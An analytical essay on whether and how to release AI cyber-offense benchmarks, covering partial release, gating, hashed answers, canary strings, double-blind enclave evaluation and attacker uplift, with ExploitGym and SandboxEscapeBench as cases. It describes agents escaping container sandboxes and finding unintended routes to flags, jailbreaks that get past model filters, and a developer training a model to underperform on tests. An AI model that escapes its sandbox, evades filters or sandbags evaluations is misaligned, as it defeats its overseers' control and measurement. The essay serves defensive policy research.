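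FrontierCyber's challenges specify a system, an objective and a starting position, and Irregular doesn't know the solutions to the open-ended ones in advance. A description of an ordinary phone and a goal would teach an attacker almost nothing. The danger is in the exploits and transcripts that the models produce. The most realistic tests therefore have the most harmful solutions, but their task descriptions aren't necessarily the most harmful.

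Those who favour withholding can reply that attackers could still use invented targets to train a model through reinforcement learning. The skills it learns may carry over to real software, and harder puzzles might teach it more valuable ones. This concern applies only to attackers who can train a model.

### One optimistic group is enough

Even if most researchers would withhold a dangerous test, one group that disagrees can publish it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this problem arises even when no one is selfish or reckless. It requires only that several groups can each act alone and that each makes honest mistakes about the consequences.

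Suppose several laboratories could each publish the same test, and that doing so would be harmful overall, with a true value of −1. Each laboratory estimates the value separately, with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. The probability *p* that a given laboratory publishes by mistake is about 16%. Because one laboratory is enough to make the test public, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, even though the estimates are correct on average. The chance that at least one of *N* laboratories publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is about 50% for four laboratories, 58% for five and 82% for 10.

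Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could take a vote, follow an existing institution's rules, or require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values vary as much as the errors in the groups' estimates. Each of four groups should then act only if its own estimate exceeds 1. Their real examples include a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for potential misuse after two studies raised fears about biological weapons.

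The model fits benchmarks imperfectly. It assumes that the groups make independent errors, whereas researchers often copy one another. MobileCybench, for instance, says it followed Cybench and BountyBench in choosing to release. Copying reduces the number of separate chances to make a mistake, but it also spreads an early mistake to the groups that copy it. The model also assumes that all the groups are deciding whether to release the same thing, but two laboratories rarely hold identical tests. If they did, because both had built them from the same public flaws, the second release would add little harm.

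The historical record is a more general problem. Bostrom and colleagues admit that people who defied their peers have often done good, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could be real even if past societies were too conformist for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes their admission. The curse can also block a useful release if every member of a consortium must approve it, because the most pessimistic member can refuse. For hacking tests, the argument gives authors a good reason to consult other groups before publishing, but it doesn't establish that those groups should say no.

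### How biology tests limit release

Researchers who test what AI systems know about biological weapons have faced a similar choice, and two well-known teams responded mainly by limiting what they asked. WMDP is a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li and colleagues, who created it, thought that a dataset of sensitive information would itself help attackers. They therefore asked about related knowledge, such as earlier steps or separate components, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The cybersecurity questions include only very simple exploit-writing tasks.

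Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because they believed that private tests were limiting research on how to reduce misuse. Their compromise, using proxy questions, made the test less informative about dangerous models. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't show that it could combine what it knows into an attack. Proxy questions are therefore least useful for the strongest models, which worry people most.

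The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to solve practical problems in virology experiments. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the original set of 322 questions with the help of 68 experts. It left out "a small portion of virology material that we judged excessively hazardous", according to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The test still showed an AI model outperforming experts. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full set, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities.

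Other developers can run at least some of this test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for all 107 text-only questions among the 279 in the July 2026 version. SecureBio keeps other tests private, and its *2025 in Review* lists several "non-public benchmarks", including World Class Bio. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, suggested a middle course for hazardous biological data, in which legitimate researchers have access but nobody posts the data where "no one can track who downloads it".

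Builders of hacking tests could copy the WMDP approach by using invented targets or asking about skills that come before an attack. The tests would be somewhat less realistic, but the virology results suggest that a test can reveal a worrying ability without including the most dangerous material.

### Software can be patched

The usual objection to comparing hacking tests with biological ones is that software, unlike a pathogen, can be repaired. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a defender can use the same AI capability as an attacker to find a weakness and patch it first. An exploit then loses its value as users install the fix. Smallpox and the 1918 influenza, whose genetic sequences were already public when Bostrom raised concerns about them in 2011, have no such fix. The worst biological case is also far worse than most software attacks, since Bostrom puts the death toll of the 1918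 virus above 50 million. Both differences support more openness about hacking tests than about biological ones.

In the short term, though, published exploits may be easier to misuse than a virus's genetic sequence. A working exploit is ready to run as soon as someone downloads it, and copying it is free. Someone with a virus's genetic sequence still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill that virologists take years to learn. SecureBio's results suggest that AI may be reducing the need for that skill, but AI doesn't supply the laboratory or materials.

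Patching also deals with only one of the harms, because it fixes a flaw but doesn't remove what a person or model learned by exploiting it. Anyone who used a benchmark to train a hacking model would still have the model after every target in the benchmark was fixed, so the difference between software and pathogens offers little reassurance about this harm.

The objection is strong for the exploits themselves, but it depends on timing. It makes permanent secrecy hard to justify for old flaws that nearly everyone has patched, but it doesn't justify publishing an exploit on the day the fix appears, when many users have yet to install it. The MobileCybench team plans to add its withheld vulnerabilities as their fixes are released, which may be too early for the same reason.

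## The case for releasing part of a test

The MobileCybench team published its environments and checks but held back its agents' exploits. Supporters of partial release would make this the normal approach. Because the parts of a test differ so much in value and risk, test builders should decide separately whether to release each one. They should also decide task by task, since one benchmark can contain both a ten-year-old flaw and one that nobody has patched.

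Under this position, an AI laboratory always publishes its results, and it also publishes its tasks and methods unless they are dangerous. If the tasks or methods are dangerous, it publishes a small subset and offers more to trusted reviewers (other laboratories, governments and relevant auditors). Readers can judge from the subset whether the tasks measure anything useful, and the reviewers can check the rest.

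A laboratory that withholds the dangerous tasks decides which tasks count as dangerous. It could hide a badly built test by calling most of the tasks dangerous and showing outsiders only the best few. Choosing the published tasks at random would prevent that, but the selection might include a working exploit for software that people still use.

### A public set and a private set

In a public and private split, the builders release some tasks, which outsiders can check, and hold out the rest, which models can't have seen in training. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. CAISI suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks, so that third parties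 can look for cheating while the evaluator keeps a held-out set.

A split can also reveal training contamination. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public tasks has probably trained on them. But a team that splits its tasks to prevent misuse will publish the harmless ones and keep the dangerous ones private, and the dangerous ones are often harder. A model may then score higher on the public set because it is easier. To prevent misuse and also detect contamination, the team needs some private tasks that match the public ones, in addition to any it considers too dangerous to release.

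### SandboxEscapeBench

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute released only part of SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026. The benchmark, described in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, measures whether an AI agent can break out of a container, a common and fairly light kind of sandbox. Each container runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that still confines the agent if it escapes the container. To succeed, the agent must read a flag stored in the virtual machine, outside the container.

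The 18 public scenarios in UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* range from careless settings that a specialist could exploit in under 10 minutes to flaws that would take one or two hours. Each belongs to a documented class of vulnerability and has a known exploit, for which the paper cites a public source. The researchers had a scientific reason to use only known flaws, since a fixed set allows controlled comparisons and the set of undiscovered flaws keeps changing. The paper also gives "security and evaluation integrity reasons" for limiting the public release, and the institute keeps a private test set for its own evaluations.

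In their impact statement, the researchers argue that the work gives attackers no new capabilities, because the models exploited only well-known misconfigurations or flaws that the team deliberately introduced. They add that anyone can already run an unsafe version of the test by asking a model to escape onto a real machine, while their own design contains an agent that escapes.

The first argument is convincing for human attackers, who could find the same exploits without the benchmark. Misconfigurations differ from patched flaws because people keep making the same mistakes, and the institute describes several of the misconfigurations as common in the real world. But attackers have had the documentation for years, so the scenarios add little to what they know. The second argument is about testing and doesn't cover using the scenarios for reinforcement learning, although 18 scenarios would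 contribute little to such training.

The public set didn't challenge the best models for long. The researchers gave each model five attempts at each scenario. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded on 56% of samples in their updated results and 49% in their original results section. Within about two months of the benchmark's publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every scenario at least once. The comparison is uneven because Mythos Preview could use 100 million tokens per attempt and Opus 4.5 only 2.5 million. Mythos Preview failed 14 attempts, and in all of them it had crashed its own sandbox.

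The saturated public set can still help test defences. A company that sells stronger containers needs attacks that reliably defeat ordinary ones. Edera, which sells such a product, ran every public scenario against it and reports in its *Container Escape Benchmark* that nothing escaped from a properly configured deployment. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but customers and competitors can repeat the test because the scenarios are public.

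Releasing some scenarios lets anyone search them for loopholes that the researchers missed, while only the institute and those it trusts can search the private ones. During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the flag. The researchers closed them and read the transcripts of successful escapes to look for more.

### Controlling who gets the rest

The team can use gated access to share tasks that are too risky for a public set, with conditions such as a promise not to pass the files on. This keeps the tasks away from casual downloaders and from web crawlers that collect training data. It also gives the team a list of who has a copy, so it can send them corrections or warn them about a problem.

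Restricting files to approved recipients fails as soon as one of them is careless or dishonest. If each of 100 recipients has a 99% chance of keeping the files safe, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. Conjecture applied the same arithmetic to its own staff. Even a temporary restriction gives software users more time to install fixes, though the delay does little to reduce the risk from checkers and training environments.

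The team also has to decide whom to admit. If it accepts only applicants from well-known employers and universities, it will turn away capable independent researchers, while a state-backed attacker may easily obtain a respectable affiliation. Checking what applicants plan to do with the material is fairer, but it takes time that a small academic team may not have.

CAISI proposes a narrower restriction, on solutions only. Its staff use AI models to review transcripts for cheating, and the models spotted shortcuts more reliably when they had each task's intended solution. CAISI therefore asks benchmark developers to distribute solutions in a consistent, machine-readable format. It suggests that developers could share them "only upon request" or make them harder to collect automatically, to keep them out of training data and away from models being tested.

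CAISI recommends this to protect the measurement. The same arrangement could keep working exploits away from criminals, but only if the developers check who is asking. Someone also has to answer the requests, which is less likely once the research team has moved on to other projects. The offer also has to include what reviewers need. Fang and colleagues, for example, offered their prompt on request, but reviewers needed the transcripts.

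Encrypting the solutions avoids some of this work. The team posts them in an encrypted file that anyone can download but only people with the key can read. Giving the key only to approved users is another form of gated access. If the team instead posts the key beside the file, people can still read the solutions easily, but a program that just copies text from the web will collect only scrambled data.

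Encryption with a published key offers no protection against a human attacker, and little against an agent that can browse the web and run code, because the agent can unlock the file during a test. A private key can still leak. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) points out that websites that encrypt their users' passwords have a similar weakness, since an intruder may find the key on the same server. After a leak, the team can lock the next version with a new key, but copies that people have already downloaded will still open with the old one.

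### Publishing hashed answers

Bricman's own proposal uses a hash function instead of a key that could be lost. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. The same text always produces the same string, so a website can store the hash of a password instead of the password itself. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A hashmark applies this method to a test by publishing readable questions with hashed answers.

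To make a test with hidden answers, several experts write questions on a sensitive subject. They hash each answer together with its question, so that an attacker cannot prepare one list of hashes and use it against every question. An auditor then sends each expert the others' questions. The experts answer the ones they can, hash those answers in the same way and return them. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered or whose hashes differ, and publishes the rest without seeing a readable answer. Developers can test a model by hashing its answers and looking for matches.

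The method fails when an attacker can list the likely answers and hash each one. Bricman tries to slow this down by choosing a deliberately slow hash function, with settings that allow about one hash a minute on one core of an ordinary 2023 processor. An attacker could still uncover a yes-or-no answer in at most two minutes. If a question asked which of a program's 5,000 functions contained a flaw, trying them all would take about three and a half days on one core, or five minutes on 1,000 cores. Multiple-choice questions like those in WMDP would be even easier. But an answer that is a long random string would take far too long to guess.

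AI models make guessing more efficient because they can put the most likely answers first. A model that rarely gets a question right on its first attempt may still produce the correct answer somewhere among 100 attempts, and checking them against the hash will show which one it is. Bricman replies that a model able to narrow the search that far already has some of the knowledge. On this view, the hash only has to make the answer harder to recover than to learn in some other way. That is a reasonable standard, but the protection will weaken as models improve and computing gets cheaper.

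Answers also need to have exactly one correct form, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash. This rules out exploits, since many different programs can exploit the same flaw and a model's working exploit would almost never match the reference solution character for character. The flag in a CTF task could be hashed, because it is short, exact and hard to guess, but this would protect very little. The person running the environment can usually look inside and read the flag, and the flag doesn't teach anyone how to carry out the attack. Hashmarks are therefore better suited to tests of specialist knowledge than to tests in which an agent attacks a running target.

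Hashing the answer doesn't help when the question itself is hazardous. An attacker who reads a question about an unreported flaw in a popular program learns that the flaw exists and where to start looking. Bricman recognises this as one of Bostrom's attention hazards, and adds that visibly hiding the answer may make people more eager to find it.

Bricman suggests hiding the sensitive questions among many less important ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If 10% of the questions are sensitive, one model could score 90% while missing all of them, and another could score 10% by answering only those correctly. He considers both extremes very unlikely, but milder versions could still mislead. He also considers locking later questions behind the answers to earlier ones, which would focus attention on the questions that remain readable. Neither approach makes a question safe if an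 attacker could use it as soon as they read it, so the builders would have to leave such questions out.

### Marking files with canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that benchmark builders place in their files so that AI developers can recognise them and remove them from training data. The builders of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced one in 2022. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own markers, so that a developer who filtered for the original would remove their files too. If a model can recite the string, the filtering probably failed and at least one document containing it was in the training data.

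The post lists several models that can reproduce the canary string, a marker placed in benchmark files so that developers can filter them out of training data: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary string and uses other methods to remove benchmark data. In the comments, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini's training explained that Google searches for the text of the benchmark questions, which also catches copies without the marker. The post argues that this is weaker than filtering by canary string and that developers should do both. The marker can identify a discussion or transcript that doesn't quote the questions, which a text search would miss.

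If a model can recite the marker string, test builders can't count on the marker to keep marked files out of training data, though the model may have learned the string from articles about benchmarks rather than from the test itself. Builders of hacking tests have further reason for caution, because someone who rewrites a published exploit in a blog post may omit the marker, and a criminal training a hacking model has no reason to filter out marked files.

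Adding a marker takes almost no effort, so builders should do it anyway. A team could also put a different string in each copy it sends to approved users, which might help it trace a leak. But a marker works only if developers choose to respect it, so a team shouldn't rely on one to justify publishing an exploit that would otherwise be too dangerous to release.

### Testing models without revealing the tasks

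Private tasks can leak through ordinary testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's interface sends the tasks to the developer's computers, where the company could record them. For this reason, testers ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark and saved the fully held-out part. In subjects such as cybersecurity, a leak could affect national security as well as future scores.

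A developer that sees the tasks could train its model to pass them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility that the developer could instead train the model to underperform on them, hiding what the model can do. Developers would be especially tempted to do this on a hacking test, where a high score may oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release.

One solution is to have a trusted third party run the test. The evaluator sends it the tasks, and the developer sends it a copy of the model. The third party runs the test on its own secure computers, reports the result, and then deletes the tasks and the model. This arrangement needs no new cryptography, and the third party's staff can read the transcripts and notice if something went wrong. NIST now tests models on data it keeps hidden, starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches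 AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

However, developers are reluctant to send their best models to anyone, because a stolen copy could do them great harm. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading company's model just to keep a benchmark private. The third party could work inside the developer's data centre, but the developer may then control the computers that hold the tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues note in *P4Bench* that the public also has to trust whoever runs the test.

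Secure hardware could reduce how much the evaluator and the developer need to trust each other. An enclave is a protected part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the company operating the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software loaded in the enclave. The developer and the evaluator each check that this hash matches the software they agreed to run before the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the tasks. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

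In 2024 the *TRUCE* project built a system for private benchmarking that offered different protections depending on how much the model's owner and the benchmark's owner trusted each other. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute also tried out an enclave that year, but with nothing confidential in it. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

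A later pilot used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had begun testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that Google couldn't see. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used a private set about harmful content in Singapore's context. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

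Trask and colleagues describe gaps in the protection. In their design, each side can hide parts of its code from the other, and software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out. Google's code relied on proprietary components that the team couldn't rewrite in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the operating system to confirm that it matched the published version.

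The guarantee holds only if the company operating the computers and the chipmaker don't collude against the users. In the pilot, Google supplied the model, ran the cloud service and provided the services that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software, so the arrangement required a lot of trust in the company whose model was being tested. Using a different cloud provider and an independent verification service would make it more convincing.

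Enclaves can also contain ordinary security mistakes. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues in a system that WhatsApp had built on similar hardware. Eight could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections, according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). One problem was that the system loaded some settings after calculating the hash, so a user who checked the hash wouldn't have noticed if an insider had changed those settings. The Gemini pilot didn't necessarily have the same faults, but a matching hash isn't enough without an expert review of the whole system.

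Hacking tests would be harder to run this way than the pilot, which used a small model on a single graphics processor and collected its answers to written prompts. A hacking agent would need a vulnerable target, tools and many rounds of interaction, all inside the protected system. The strongest models would also need a cluster of connected machines, which Trask and colleagues have not yet tried. They report that computing costs are no longer the main obstacle and that legal agreements and code review take more effort. A hacking test would require more code review because its environments contain far more code than a list of prompts.

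Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could eventually help with cybersecurity tests, because a model that tampered with its sandbox would change the hash and stop the test. But the chip calculates the hash as software loads, and they acknowledge elsewhere that an administrator with access to a poorly configured enclave could change the code afterwards. A hacking agent might do the same, so the enclave would need continuous monitoring and a separate sandbox around the agent, in addition to the initial hash check.

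## Whether published tasks help human attackers

Gated access, encryption and secure hardware all take time and money. They are worth using only if publishing the whole test would give attackers real counterfactual uplift, meaning help beyond what they already have. Estimating this uplift means comparing an attacker who has the published material with one who has the same skills, budget and AI models but must rely on whatever else is available.

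The uplift from published material is *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the attacker's chance of success with the material and *p*₀ is the chance without it. An expert who would probably break in anyway has a high *p*₀ and so gains little. A beginner who can't use the material gains almost nothing, because their *p*₁ is close to zero. The people who gain most are stuck on the step that the publication supplies. Saved time counts too, because an attacker who finishes in a week instead of a month can move on to other targets.

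Nobody appears to have measured these probabilities for a published AI benchmark, but it is possible to work out which parts of a given benchmark attackers could already get elsewhere.

### What ExploitGym added to the public record

ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, is a useful example here because it is large and its sources are documented. It has 898 tasks built on flaws in real software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from Chrome's V8 engine and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn that input into a working exploit.

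Every flaw came from a public tracker or database, and the affected software's maintainers had released a fix before the team included the flaw. Some sources had already made more public than others.

| Source of the flaws | Already public | What the team added |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service | Triggering input, patch and a running environment | New builds in which an attack can run to completion |
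| OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software | Description and patch | Triggering inputs |
| Chrome's issue tracker | Reports and patches, with triggering inputs attached or in the accompanying tests | Confirmed inputs and working builds |
| kernelCTF, Google's programme for Linux exploits | Complete exploits, explanations and kernel files | Inputs that only trigger the flaw |
| syzbot, an automated bug-finder for Linux | Triggering program, kernel files and patch | Checks that each one works in a common setup |

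For the kernelCTF flaws, ExploitGym contains less information than the public record. Participants in kernelCTF submit working exploits with detailed explanations. Wang and colleagues reduced each exploit to an input that triggers the flaw and removed the exploitation details from the description. An attacker interested in those flaws would learn more from the original submissions than from ExploitGym.

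The entries for the OSV flaws, by contrast, had no triggering inputs, so the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write them and then checked by hand that each one matched the published description. These inputs are new and save an attacker a hard step. But the model is commercially available, so an attacker could have asked it for such inputs too, although Anthropic's filters might have blocked some of the requests.

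Much of the remaining work was packaging. The OSS-Fuzz programs contained checks that stop a program at its first memory error, so the team rebuilt them all without those checks and repaired many broken builds. In Chrome's tracker, they found 403 candidate flaws with a triggering input and an identifiable fix, and kept the 185 that they could validate. Every finished task runs in a container, has switches for standard defences, and includes a flag that the agent can reach only by running code it isn't authorised to run. AI models also read each successful transcript to decide whether the agent used the intended flaw, which matters to researchers but not to a criminal, who can use any flaw that works.

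The benchmark lacks complete exploits for most of its tasks. Wang and colleagues explain that such exploits are extremely difficult to write, and they acknowledge that some of the flaws may not be exploitable. Their experiments produced possible solutions to a total of 239 tasks. An attacker can't learn from the results whether the flaws in the other 659 can be exploited.

Anyone can download the tasks. Version 1.0 contains 869 of them, according to *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam* by the security writer Ken Huang (2026). The code's Apache 2.0 licence lets people use and change it for any purpose, and the task data keep the licences of the projects they came from.

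According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), the ExploitGym project took about three months, which gives a rough idea of how much work a download saves an attacker. The team drew on four universities and research institutes and had help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a small criminal group would have struggled to do the same work.

ExploitGym is of little help to someone who wants to break into a particular computer, because nearly all the useful facts about each flaw were already public. It is more useful to someone developing an attack agent, who needs hundreds of working targets and a reliable way to score the agent's attempts.

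### Models with filters and models without them

Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit. They switched off the target's standard defences, and the AI companies disabled their safety filters under programmes for approved researchers. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. The other four models succeeded on no more than 15 each. Running GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, or about $260 per success, counting failed attempts.

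These totals overstate the threat because the defences were off. When the team switched them on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. But the totals also understate the threat, because they exclude break-ins that used a flaw other than the intended one, which would have served an attacker just as well. Counting those, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210.

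The team also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on. The filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent used any tools. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 successful requests to the model, only explored, and made no progress towards an exploit. An attacker who had only this service and used it this way would have gained nothing from the benchmark.

Real attackers would try harder than the team did in this experiment, which used its ordinary prompt and did not disguise the purpose. Attackers can use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. A request that gets past the model still has to get past separate monitoring systems, and OpenAI sets tighter limits for accounts it considers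 risky. These layers make the filtered service a poor tool for writing exploits, though the figures come from OpenAI, which sells the service.

A model is far more capable without its safeguards. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym with safeguards off, while the launched version refuses to write exploits. Without safeguards, the model also exploited some V8 flaws from the previous three months and found two previously unknown ones in the process. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that both models broke into a simulated network where nobody had planted a way in, but warns that this doesn't reflect how they perform in public use.

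Someone with unrestricted access to a model that is good at hacking would hardly need a collection of old flaws, but that access is meant for a small number of people. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, only to verified defenders, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. A criminal who stole or faked a defender's account would get much more help from the model than from the benchmark.

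Company filters don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can train the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. In May, lack of skill limited these models more than refusals did. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved four of the 898 tasks and refused 23. It cost $6.39 per task attempted, or about $1,400 per task solved.

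That obstacle is shrinking. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (November 2026), agents running in parallel on GLM-5.2, the next version, solved 97.5% of Cybench. They also did better on ExploitGym than proprietary models with the same budget. An equal budget tends to favour a cheap model, so GLM-5.2 may still trail the best closed models, but attackers can get substantial help with exploits from a model that no company is monitoring.

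Published tasks become less useful to attackers in one way as open-weight models improve, because the models can do more of the preparation themselves. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests how far agents can get with only a security update. In 100 tasks from 53 widely used projects, the agents received compiled versions of a program from before and after the update, without source code or any description of the flaw. They turned some of the updates into working exploits, though not reliably. The tests ran with safeguards disabled, so the results apply to an attacker who has bypassed the filters or has an equally good open model. Such an attacker can start from the updates that software companies send to every customer instead of waiting for a benchmark.

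The same models make a benchmark more useful for measuring agents. The *DoGNAVY-Exploit* results come from public tests, which let the researchers measure how much their arrangement of agents improved on a simpler one. A criminal group could make the same comparison in private and keep whichever agent did best. It could no longer tell which was best once most of its agents solved nearly every task, so this kind of help also fades as a benchmark saturates. ExploitGym still has many unsolved tasks, so both researchers and attackers can use it to compare agents.

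### What happens after someone publishes a flaw

No published study appears to trace a real attack to the files of an AI benchmark. The closest evidence comes from older research on whether publishing more detail about ordinary software flaws leads to more attacks.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Ransbotham and Mitra compared attacks on flaws made public through full disclosure, which gives everyone the details, with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks came earlier in the life of the flaw, but there were no more attacks in total. The effect was larger when many other flaws were being reported, and the researchers suggest that attackers may deliberately strike when security staff are busy.

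If publishing a benchmark has the same effect, it mainly leaves defenders less time, which matters most for recently patched flaws. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that nobody randomly assigned the flaws to full or limited disclosure. People may have been quicker to publish full details of the kinds of flaw that attackers were going to use anyway.

An earlier study, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), found that patches can set off attacks. When a company patched a flaw that had not been public, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. One would expect this spike if attackers learn from patches, as the agents in *CyberBinGym* did. The study also found that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until someone published the flaw, then fell rapidly. This fall is harder to interpret, because publication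 may have prompted users to protect themselves, or attackers may have lost interest in a flaw that many people were watching.

Every flaw in ExploitGym had a patch before the team included it. So on this evidence, the most dangerous period had begun before the benchmark appeared, and for the older flaws it had probably ended. A benchmark that adds each flaw on the day of its patch would release its files during that period.

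Both studies describe a time when a person had to turn the published information into an attack. If AI agents can build an exploit from a brief notice and a patch, leaving out the details hinders attackers less, and a similar study today should show a smaller difference between full and limited disclosure. The details would still help attackers with flaws that agents can't yet exploit unaided.

Ready-made attack tools spread more easily than information about flaws. Mirai was malicious software that took over internet-connected devices in 2016. SecurityWeek recounts that other people produced copycat versions after its source code came out. This is a single case, and Mirai was a finished tool that had already worked on real victims, so it is better evidence about publishing working exploits than about publishing the vulnerable programs in a benchmark.

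### A trial with human participants

Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving help to some people and not to others. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to do this with AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial, which had 157 participants, from novices to people with technical skills. Only half could use AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants worked through three multi-step simulated attacks.

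Access to AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole attack. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and five points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither the differences in speed nor most of the differences in completion were statistically significant.

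A trial can produce a result like this even when the effect is real. If about half the people in each group complete a task, a comparison between two groups of 78 has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. The margin for novices was wider still because they were only part of the sample. An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size had little chance of confirming it.

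The trial tested help from AI, and everyone in it had the same tasks, so it doesn't measure how much publishing a benchmark helps attackers. Novices gained most on the opening steps. Aguirre and colleagues call this an "onboarding" effect, in which the AI gave novices some basic skills and perhaps the motivation to continue. A practice target with clear instructions could do the same for a beginner. But beginners already have hundreds of free CTF exercises written to teach them, and a set of hard browser and kernel flaws would be a poor starting point.

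Refusals slowed down the participants who had AI. Half of them got at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages. The refusals were a much weaker barrier than the filters that stopped every GPT-5.5 run on ExploitGym, possibly because participants could rephrase their questions, unlike an agent with a fixed prompt. The participants' models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were far less capable than the best models of late 2026, so a new trial might find a larger effect from AI help. That would raise both *p*₀ and *p*₁ in any study of published tasks.

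### From benchmark scores to real attacks

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, warn against treating high scores as evidence that the public needs to know or that the tests are dangerous. Supporters of publishing make the first argument, and supporters of withholding make the second. Assessing a risk requires identifying a way of causing harm, then estimating how often people will use it and how much damage each use will do. A benchmark shows something a model could do and partly indicates how often attackers would use it, since they prefer tools that work, but it gives no information about the damage.

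One argument is that attackers adopt a new tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, needs little expertise or gets past existing defences. Phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, shows why these conditions matter. Language models have been able to write convincing phishing emails since at least 2023. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing between 2022 and 2023, and an industry group reported a sudden drop in 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web domains. The difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had limited phishing.

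Exploits are a less reassuring example because few people can write the browser exploits that Google pays for, whereas many can write a plausible email. A tool that gives attackers something they lack is more likely to change what they do than one that produces more of what they already have. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote in January 2025, and Aguirre and colleagues report that the first real cases of AI misuse in hacking have appeared since then.

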